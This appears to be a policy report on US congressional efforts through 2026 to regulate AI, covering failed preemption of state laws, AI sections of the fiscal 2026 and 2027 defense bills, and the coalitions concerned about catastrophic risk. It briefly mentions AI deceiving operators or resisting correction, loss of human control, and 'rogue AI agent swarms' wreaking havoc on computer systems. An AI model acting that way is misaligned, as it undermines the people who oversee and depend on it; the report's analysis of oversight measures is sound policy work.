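Supporters of the ban complained, reasonably, that states and localities had about 1,000 AI bills pending or in force, and they wanted a single federal framework instead. Obernolte said that Congress had to get its act together and regulate AI in interstate commerce. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, reportedly liked the idea of a pause but wanted a shorter one. Alvarez (2025), who opposed the ban in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, conceded that small companies' worries about the cost of complying with many different laws "may not be baseless".

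The argument is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. A company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict law in California would affect customers in Texas, who had no say in it. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people in every state, and the federal government has most of the classified knowledge that testers would need to assess the danger.

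The figure of 1,000 bills exaggerates the burden, though, since companies only have to obey the ones that pass. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed blocking state laws, counted around 100 measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted in 2025.

A bigger problem was that the ban would start at once, before any national standard existed. Guthrie told his committee that he hoped Congress would find a solution and admitted that it had not yet done so. Alvarez argues that legal conflicts between states often prompt Congress to act, as conflicting court rulings on online platforms did in the 1990s. By that reasoning, a ten-year ban would have made a national standard less likely, because companies already free of state rules would have little reason to ask for federal ones. The objection is weaker against the short pause that Polis seemed to want.

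### The Senate version and the broadband money

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which required the ban to affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee tied it to federal broadband subsidies. The committee's June 5 text would have withheld them from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz linked the ban more closely to $500 million in new funding. Observers disagreed about how much money a state could lose.

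Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a state regulating AI would lose access only to the new $500 million, but Alvarez thought the penalty probably extended to the whole $42.5 billion broadband program. The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives her reading some support. It would have let a Commerce Department official cancel "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws, without limiting the cancellation to that money.

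If, for example, a state with an $800 million broadband grant had accepted $10 million more and then enforced a law on chatbots, the official could arguably have canceled all $810 million. A state that turned down the $10 million could have kept both its old grant and its chatbot law. The final Senate text was therefore weaker than the House ban, but a state that took the new money without reading the conditions closely could have unknowingly put its old grant at risk.

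Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators disliked the risk to popular internet grants, and some thought their own states had valuable AI rules. Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against the ban on state AI regulation. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes the letter and an appeal from parents whose children had died as a result of online harms.

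### The compromise that collapsed overnight

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican critics, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. Their amendment shortened the pause from ten years to five and protected several kinds of general law that Blackburn cared about, including laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But states could enforce these laws only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

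That condition could have undone much of the protection, since a company accused of endangering children could have argued in court that the state's law burdened AI too heavily. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids" in the committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Section 230 is the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The amendment's list of protected laws did not mention catastrophic risk or frontier model testing.

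Blackburn backed out of the deal during the night of June 30. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. Then he withdrew the compromise. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. He suggested that the Senate use a voice vote, which would not record who supported the measure, to adopt Blackburn's separate amendment striking the ban entirely.

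Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. The Congressional Record gives the result of vote 363 as 99 to 1. According to Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. Tillis also voted against the whole budget bill, which the Senate passed 51 to 50 at noon, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version two days later, and Trump signed it on July 4.

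### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Cruz had led the Senate campaign for the ban but voted to strike it, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean opposition to the ban. Once Cruz had given up, a Republican who still wanted to block state laws gained nothing by voting no, and could help the budget bill by removing a provision that Greene had promised to vote against. Alvarez, who wrote for the liberal Center for American Progress, had reason to present the vote as a national consensus, but she blamed the ban's failure on bad drafting and the budget rules, and denied that nearly all senators opposed the idea.

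The number of firm opponents is uncertain, but the seat count gives a rough minimum. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats and were united against the ban, so they needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that a "handful" of Republican dissenters was enough. If Cruz was right about his compromise, a majority of the Senate would have accepted a five-year pause hours earlier. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Blackburn had agreed to that pause before changing her mind.

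Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke on the floor before the vote, and neither cited catastrophic risk. Blackburn said that Congress had failed to pass laws on emerging technology, while states were protecting children, entertainers, broadcasters and authors. In a statement after the vote, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, emphasized children and local communities (Sen. Markey's office, *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium*, 2025). According to The Markup, the Republican dissenters' reasons were deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments.

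Nobody seems to have compiled all 99 senators' reasons, so it is unknown how many had catastrophe in mind. Catastrophic risk did not come up in the floor debate, but this is weak evidence that no senator was thinking of it, because the rules that night allowed only two minutes of debate per amendment, split between the two sides. A senator with one minute would naturally give the reason that most colleagues already accepted.

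Greene came closer than any of these senators to a catastrophic-risk argument, although as a House member she had no vote on the amendment. In a June post quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Greene slams AI regulation ban in 'spending bill'*, she wrote, "We have no idea what AI will be capable of in the next ..." and called tying states' hands "potentially dangerous". She put states' rights first, but the uncertainty she described is also a main reason to worry about frontier models.

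The vote showed that Congress could not easily take away state AI rules without offering something in return, but not that a majority wanted a federal safety rule. Striking the ban left the law unchanged, so a senator could vote to strike it and still oppose all federal regulation of AI. Cruz voted to strike it, and by September he was promoting waivers from federal rules. Even if all 47 Democrats and independents and four Republicans had wanted a safety law, they would have been nine votes short of the 60 normally needed to pass one.

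### The second attempt, through the defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Neither chamber's version of the bill included it, and Scalise had not released any text, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA*. Opponents had to keep preemption out of the negotiated bill. Such a bill usually gets a single up-or-down vote in each chamber, so they would have had no chance to strike the provision as Blackburn had done in July.

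This time the president backed the idea openly. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that on November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led the lobbying, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supported a federal standard that would override state rules. Some proposals would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal requirements, so this attempt may have offered something in return.

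The leaders of the defense committees refused. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, objected mainly on procedural grounds. He said the defense bill traditionally takes in outside provisions when the leaders of the relevant committees agree, and these leaders had not agreed. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the proposal a giveaway to big technology companies and said it diminished states' rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Reed had backed the 2024 plan to control extreme AI risks, but he did not raise those risks here.

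Josh Hawley, who had introduced the bill to require AI testing two months earlier, also opposed preemption. The Washington Stand reports that he praised the states for acting and attributed much of the interest in a ban to Silicon Valley. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the plan. More than 290 state lawmakers also wrote to oppose it.

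Eighty-one House Democrats signed a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published on November 26. They warned about deepfakes, scams, biased automated systems and chatbots that had encouraged suicide. They came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when they praised California's new law on frontier developers, which they described as "basic transparency and safety requirements". But the signers included Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Bill Foster, three of the members most worried about AI safety, which suggests that some opponents of preemption feared a catastrophe but emphasized harms that more of their colleagues recognized.

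Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He said Republican leaders were still looking for another bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in". Five days later, negotiators released the final text, which contained other AI provisions but no preemption.

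No member had to vote on this second attempt, so it is weaker evidence about any one person than a roll call. It is in some ways better evidence about Congress than the 99–1 vote, because Republicans such as Rogers and Hawley resisted a public request from their own president before the outcome was clear, and nobody joined them just to be on the winning side. Rogers' objection was about how to write a defense bill, though, and he might have supported the same language elsewhere.

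Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to an unusual coalition of child-safety groups, the populist Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and leftists such as Bernie Sanders. It argues that these groups agreed only on opposing a ban on state AI laws without a strong federal alternative, and that the industry would have to offer more next time. That seems right, but the coalition's breadth was also a weakness, because a child-safety group and an organization worried about superintelligence could both oppose preemption without agreeing on what a strong federal alternative would contain.

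### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. StateScoop reported that he announced a "ONE RULE" order on social media, complaining that companies could not be expected to get 50 approvals every time they wanted to do something. He signed the order, titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose the broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* put the leftover money at $21 billion across all states and territories, 42 times the fund Cruz had used. The administration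 was reviving, on a larger scale, a method the Senate had removed from the budget bill in July.

The order's funding condition had a weaker legal basis than Cruz's would have had. Congress had created the broadband program without any condition about AI laws, and a state that lost money could argue that only Congress could add one. The order also told two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to consider steps that might override some state rules, and those steps could also end up in court. Until a judge ruled or Congress acted, state AI laws remained in force, but a state considering a new one had to weigh the risk of being sued and losing a grant.

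In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, an admission that he still needed Congress. He said the bill should not override state laws protecting children, whose loss had been the most common objection from Blackburn and many Democrats. The order listed a few other exceptions, including states' own purchases and use of AI, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. California's law on frontier developers could therefore have been among the first overridden. In 2026 the two sides began to bargain over what Congress would replace it with.

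## What Congress enacted through defense law

The fiscal 2026 NDAA became law on December 18, 2025, a week after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Republican leaders had tried and failed to add preemption of such laws to the defense bill. The act requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI and to assess the AI models it already uses. Its AI sections were the main provisions bearing on catastrophic risk that the 119th Congress had enacted by early December 2026. Almost all of them bind the government rather than AI companies.

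### Why the defense bill worked

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill. One reason is that the bill is reliable, with the Senate Armed Services Committee counting its fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th in a row.

The fiscal 2026 version also had wide support. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it 26 to 1 in July 2025 (*FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*), and the full Senate passed it 77 to 20 in October (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). The final text runs to 1,259 pages and covers subjects from batteries to munitions factories, so few members cast these votes because of AI.

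Committee jurisdiction also mattered, because a section that gives orders only to the Pentagon needs the agreement of the armed services committees and hardly anyone else. Preemption and Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill had both depended on other committees. Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican behind the main AGI provision, sits on the Armed Services Committee and chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee.

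AI companies also had little reason to object. The defense provisions mostly require officials to hold meetings, write standards and send reports, whereas S. 2938 would fine companies for not cooperating with testing. Some companies could gain, because the law encourages the military to buy more AI. But the provisions barely apply to models that companies build and never sell to the military.

### From an AGI committee to an AI futures committee

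Rounds introduced S. 2604 on July 31, 2025. The bill would have the Secretary of Defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, and it defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (Congress.wiki, *S. 2604*, 2025).

Kraus reports that an earlier version of the defense bill used the same definition as S. 2604, so the two texts clearly had a common source. It is less clear which came first, because the Armed Services Committee had approved its defense bill three weeks before Rounds introduced S. 2604. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that negotiators combined Section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill with Section 235 of the House's, and that ARI helped shape both.

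The result was Section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces in full.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None, though the duties mention AGI four times |
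| Chairs | Deputy Secretary of Defense and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same |
| Other members | Deputy heads of the military services, four under secretaries, the chief AI officer and others from the Pentagon | The same |
| Main duties | Forecast progress toward AGI, study adversaries, plan the military's adoption of AGI | The same subjects, plus a policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks |
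| Human control | Not mentioned | Guardrails for human decision-making, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Deadlines | Formed by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027; ends December 31, 2027 | The same |

The most important change concerned human control. S. 2604 mentions "ethical and policy guardrails", but only as part of a strategy for adopting AGI. Section 1535 adds technical guardrails, which must maintain "appropriate human decision making" to the extent practical. The committee must also assess how AI could affect commanders, including their ability to override it. This assessment is the closest the law comes to addressing loss of control. The law requires the Pentagon to study overrides but not to ensure that every system has one, and it never mentions AI that deceives its operators or resists correction.

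Negotiators also softened the push for the military to acquire AGI. Rounds's bill would have had the committee consider purchase commitments, loans and partnerships with companies as ways to do so. Section 1535 calls only for "broad resource requirements" and for adoption to be "risk-informed".

The new title drops AGI, but the new wording is usefully broader. The policy has to cover any system more advanced than those that existed at the time, whether or not it approaches AGI, so the requirement applies even if officials think AGI is decades away. The lack of a definition does leave the Pentagon to decide which systems count.

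The committee's membership is the same in both versions, and it is a weakness. Every member comes from the Defense Department, with no seat reserved for the Energy Department, CAISI or an outside scientist. The members have the rank to change military policy but may know less about how frontier models fail than people who test them every week.

### Whether the committee has met

The Pentagon had to form the committee by April 1, 2026. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material as of June 30 showing whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. Nothing made public since then appears to settle the question. The Pentagon may have formed the committee on time without saying so, since the law does not require it to announce the committee's formation or meetings.

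At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing. His March 3 letter, which appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), requested the briefing within 60 days, or by May 2. He suggested that the committee study whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and how the United States would detect secret AI projects in Chinese data centers.

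The first of these questions is central to the fear of losing control. But Banks, like several Republicans at the China committee's 2025 hearing, approached it in terms of competition with Beijing, asking mainly whether it might give one country a lasting lead. His letter did not mention the override language.

The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it would need to meet four times before its report was due if it first met on April 1, but only twice if it first met in October. Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members may send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later.

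Congress and the public will be able to judge the report because the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. The report is due four weeks after the 119th Congress ends, so the next Congress will have to decide what to do with it. The committee will then have 11 months left and no other assignments with deadlines.

There is no automatic penalty if the report is late, but Congress can impose one afterward, often by withholding travel money. The Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill, printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would hold back 15 percent of the Air Force Secretary's office travel budget until he delivers a missile strategy that the fiscal 2026 law required. Congress could do the same for the AI report if enough members noticed it was missing and cared enough to act.

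### Testing the military's own models

Section 1533 creates a Pentagon-wide team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires standards for performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The idea came from the Senate committee's July 2025 bill, according to *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI for military* (Maher, 2025).

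This section is mainly about adopting AI, and its stated purpose includes the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models. Testing could still catch a model that behaves dangerously. The Pentagon must also have procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so it could draw on CAISI's work. But Congress did not require a test for deception or resistance to human control, and the team will decide what the tests look for.

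The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to form the team, and has until June 1, 2027, to finish the assessment framework and January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems. A model already in wide military use when the law took effect could therefore go unassessed for just over two years. The month the law passed, Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel commercial AI from companies such as Google and xAI.

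Many important systems might never qualify as major, because a major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and cannot be used only for research or testing. If the Pentagon gave 200 analysts a model that helps choose targets, Section 1533 would not require officials to complete an assessment of it by 2028, though they could still assess it and their guidelines for future models might cover it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have the fewest users.

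Congress also would not learn about delays from these briefings. The Secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days after completing each step, so he does not have to brief them on a step he never completes.

### Keeping models from thieves

Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says this work includes identifying weaknesses in AI supply chains. The provision reduces the risk of weaponization, because a government that steals a leading model can remove its safeguards.

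The guidance is voluntary, so a company with poor security could ignore it. Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop AI security standards, covering risks such as theft, insider threats and tampering with training data, and then to add them to its contracting rules. Companies that want military contracts will have to comply. This is the closest the law comes to a binding safety duty on frontier developers, though it concerns who can access a model rather than what the model might do by itself.

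Congress was also worried that the standards could slow AI down, so the Pentagon has to weigh that harm against their security benefits. The Pentagon was required to give Congress a progress report on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. This leaves people less time to notice and stop a mistake, but it isn't in itself a loss of control, because the weapon may be doing what its commander intended.

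Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let people use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet this requirement by studying an area, deciding to send in the weapon and then letting it operate alone, without approving every shot. Senior officials normally have to approve a new system before its development and again before its use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, who also co-chairs the AI steering committee, can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

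Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The section does not clearly require another notice if the Deputy Secretary extends a waiver, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close.

The section does not limit how many waivers the Pentagon can grant. If the Pentagon failed to report one, Congress might still learn of it from the annual reports on autonomous weapons that the fiscal 2025 law requires through 2029.

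### Nuclear and biological weapons

The fiscal 2025 NDAA, which the previous Congress passed in December 2024, includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is the clearest position Congress has enacted on keeping people in control of a catastrophic weapon, but it is weaker than a ban. It creates no offense and doesn't require the Pentagon to report on how it follows the policy.

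In 2023, Democrats Edward Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck tried to go further by prohibiting AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

The fiscal 2026 law seems to have done much less on biology. The Congressional Research Service summary, which covers selected provisions, lists none aimed at people using AI to make biological weapons. This is surprising, given how often members and witnesses raised that danger. The most likely reason is that the threat comes mainly from outsiders using commercial models, over which the armed services committees have little authority.

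None of the provisions below appears to carry a penalty for the Pentagon. Any follow-up the law requires is a report, briefing or notice.

| Provision | What it mainly concerns | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 (steering committee) | Adoption and adversaries' AI, with some attention to loss of control | Public report by January 31, 2027 |
| Section 1533 (model assessments) | Adoption | Briefing after each completed step |
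| Section 6601 (guidance against theft) | Weaponization | – |
| Section 1513 (contractors' security) | Weaponization | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
| Section 1061 (autonomous weapons) | Human control of weapons | Notice within 30 days of a waiver |
| Nuclear policy (fiscal 2025 law) | Human control of weapons | None |

### Lasting capacity or planning duties?

ARI, which worked to get both sections into the final law, considers them a real achievement. It says that Section 1533 puts oversight of military AI on "a durable institutional footing", and that the steering committee gives the country a high-level way to watch for transformative AI before it arrives.

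Basumallik and colleagues are more doubtful, warning that such committees can become "a box-checking exercise" unless a senior member devotes time and influence to them. They don't dismiss the idea, though. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. A program to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, one of the most successful nonproliferation efforts in history, also began as a proposed amendment to the defense bill.

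ARI's description fits Section 1533 better than Section 1535. Section 1533's assessment team closes at the end of 2030, but the Pentagon must choose another office to take over its duties by then and report on that office's work for three more years. Section 1535's steering committee ends in December 2027 with no required successor. If AGI arrives in 2028, the committee that Congress created to prepare for it will no longer exist unless Congress extends it or the Pentagon keeps it going voluntarily.

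The Pentagon's leadership may be a bigger obstacle than the dates. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Kraus thinks the assessments could focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests. That seems likely because Congress set no minimum standard, so officials could comply fully with Section 1533 and still write an easy test.

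The same strategy shows why even a vague statutory duty helps. Hegseth set up a team to remove obstacles to AI development. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the team can waive requirements that are not in statute. It could therefore waive an internal testing rule, but not Section 1533.

The best evidence that Congress has built lasting capacity is probably its series of rules on autonomous weapons. In the fiscal 2024 law, Congress required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09. It added annual reports in the fiscal 2025 law and notices of waivers in the fiscal 2026 law. Each step was small, but Congress now gets fairly regular information that it lacked three years earlier. The rules mostly help Congress monitor the Pentagon, and it would need further laws to control what the Pentagon does.

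### The fiscal 2027 bill

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a fiscal 2027 defense bill that would turn the review process for autonomous weapons into law and specify what "human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off. The system would need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and it would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, near misses and unintended behavior in one place.

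These rules address loss of control much more directly than anything in the fiscal 2026 law, because they would require a way to stop the system and not just a study of overrides. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, for example by recommending a city to strike. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed banning AI from that role in a separate bill.

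The text mostly follows a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished its work. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. Republicans could have left the language out, so its inclusion is better evidence of bipartisan agreement than a vote on the whole defense bill.

It is less clear that they agreed out of concern about catastrophic risk. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and much of the new interest in the Senate was a reaction to the administration's policies. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would test whether the weapons work as expected faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

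The House bill would give the Pentagon more freedom. The Pentagon would have a year to update its autonomous-weapons policy and would have to identify which commanders are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, lists a House provision for reporting and fixing AI incidents across the department. Both bills include some form of incident reporting, so it is probably more likely to remain in the final bill after negotiations than the nuclear ban, which the House bill does not seem to contain.

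A Senate provision, Section 1654, would also begin to fill the gap on biology by having the Pentagon develop standards for evaluating biological threats that could arise from AI models. The section's title refers to procurement requirements, so the standards would presumably apply to companies selling models to the military. That would cover several frontier developers, but not open models or companies that stay out of defense work.

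AGI is less prominent than it was the year before. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a March list of proposals from a group that supports veterans in Congress, included two on AGI. One would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the department's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. No section title in the Senate bill's AI chapter mentions AGI, though either proposal could appear in the text of a section.

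*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in the year. An exemption could matter for safety because competitors that agree to slow down or withhold a dangerous model may risk breaking antitrust law.

None of this was law by early December. The bill had lost some of its usual support in the Senate. The committee approved it by only 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On July 14, a motion to move toward debating it failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The AI sections probably didn't cause the loss of support, since Democrats wrote much of the language on weapons.

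By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators can merge a House bill with a Senate committee's text, so the AI provisions could still become law without a Senate debate. The delay was worse for senators who had hoped to amend the bill on the floor, including Grassley and Coons, who had a whistleblower amendment.

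## The alliance of populist conservatives, security-minded Republicans and Democrats

Members who feared advanced AI fell roughly into four groups: populist conservatives, security-minded Republicans, safety-minded Democrats and the progressive left. They agreed more about the danger than about what to do. For example, Mike Rounds wanted the Pentagon to plan for adopting AGI, while Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw superintelligence.

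### Populist conservatives

Josh Hawley explained his view most fully at the National Conservatism Conference on September 4, 2025, 25 days before he introduced his testing bill. He mainly criticized transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He said that Silicon Valley's leaders held this belief with religious fervor, and that AI built on their terms would take away working people's jobs and liberty. He described two decades of new technology as a transfer of power "from us to them".

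Hawley proposed reserving most jobs for humans, including all driving, and making companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also wanted to let people sue over the use of their data, repeal Section 230, and leave states free to pass their own AI laws. In one sentence, he called for the government to inspect all frontier systems, to "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He did not mention loss of control or weapons.

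The speech put Hawley at odds with President Trump. On the same day, Sam Altman and other technology executives praised Trump in person, with Mark Zuckerberg seated beside the president, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. In June 2026, Hawley told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of the worker and the family, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

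Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene shared his distrust of the industry but talked more about children, artists and states' rights. Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser with no seat in Congress, came closer to talking about catastrophe. In a statement quoted in Curi (2026), *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, he accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers of AI and putting "the nation and mankind in jeopardy".

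### Security-minded Republicans

Rounds, Nathaniel Moran and John Moolenaar were much less hostile to American AI companies. They worried mainly that China would gain the advantage, although Moran also feared AI that people could not control. Moolenaar wanted to track advanced chips, and Rounds wanted a Pentagon committee to prepare for AGI. Moran joined Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act and wrote his own bill on reporting incidents.

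All these measures would let American companies keep building more powerful models. They barely address jobs, which took up much of Hawley's speech.

### Safety-minded Democrats

Richard Blumenthal, Lieu, Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Jill Tokuda focused more on how the models behave. In 2025 Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in any country could endanger the whole world. In September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. Solender quotes them as arguing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that agents could wreak havoc on computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

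These Democrats mostly preferred testing, incident reports and powers to stop a dangerous model. Lieu also privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House, which it did in November.

There was less agreement about who should hold these powers. Lori Trahan, who worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She did not want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the administration had put much of its own testing.

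### The progressive left

Bernie Sanders listed his concerns as questions in an article for *The Guardian*. He first asked who should control the change to an AI economy, naming Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires. He then asked about jobs, citing his own report's finding that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He went on to ask about democracy, teenagers' friendships with chatbots, data centers and robot soldiers.

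The first paragraph of Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* raised the fear that humans could lose control of the planet, and his last question was whether that could happen. He had recently discussed AI with Geoffrey Hinton, who told him that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sanders made loss of control his main argument for the ban and pause he proposed with Greg Casar. He argued that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of their technology, it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* describes Sanders as also part of a progressive push for public ownership. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat,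 also backed a pause in mid-September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

| Group | What they feared most | Preferred remedy | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist conservatives | Technology companies gaining power over workers and families | Government testing, lawsuits, state laws | Cut it off from American technology (Bannon) |
| Security-minded Republicans | China gaining the advantage, and for some also loss of control | Chip controls, military planning, emergency shutdown | Stay ahead of it |
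| Safety-minded Democrats | Models that companies cannot control | Testing, incident reports, power to stop a model | No single position |
| Progressive left | Billionaires' power, lost jobs and loss of control | A pause, a ban on superintelligence | Negotiate a treaty |

Almost all of them wanted humans to stay in control of AI, and most doubted that companies would ensure this on their own. Their disagreements did not follow party lines. On jobs, Hawley was closer to Sanders than to Rounds. Hawley and Sanders both talked about truck drivers and cited a prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Sanders attributed the prediction to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Hawley to an unnamed chief executive.

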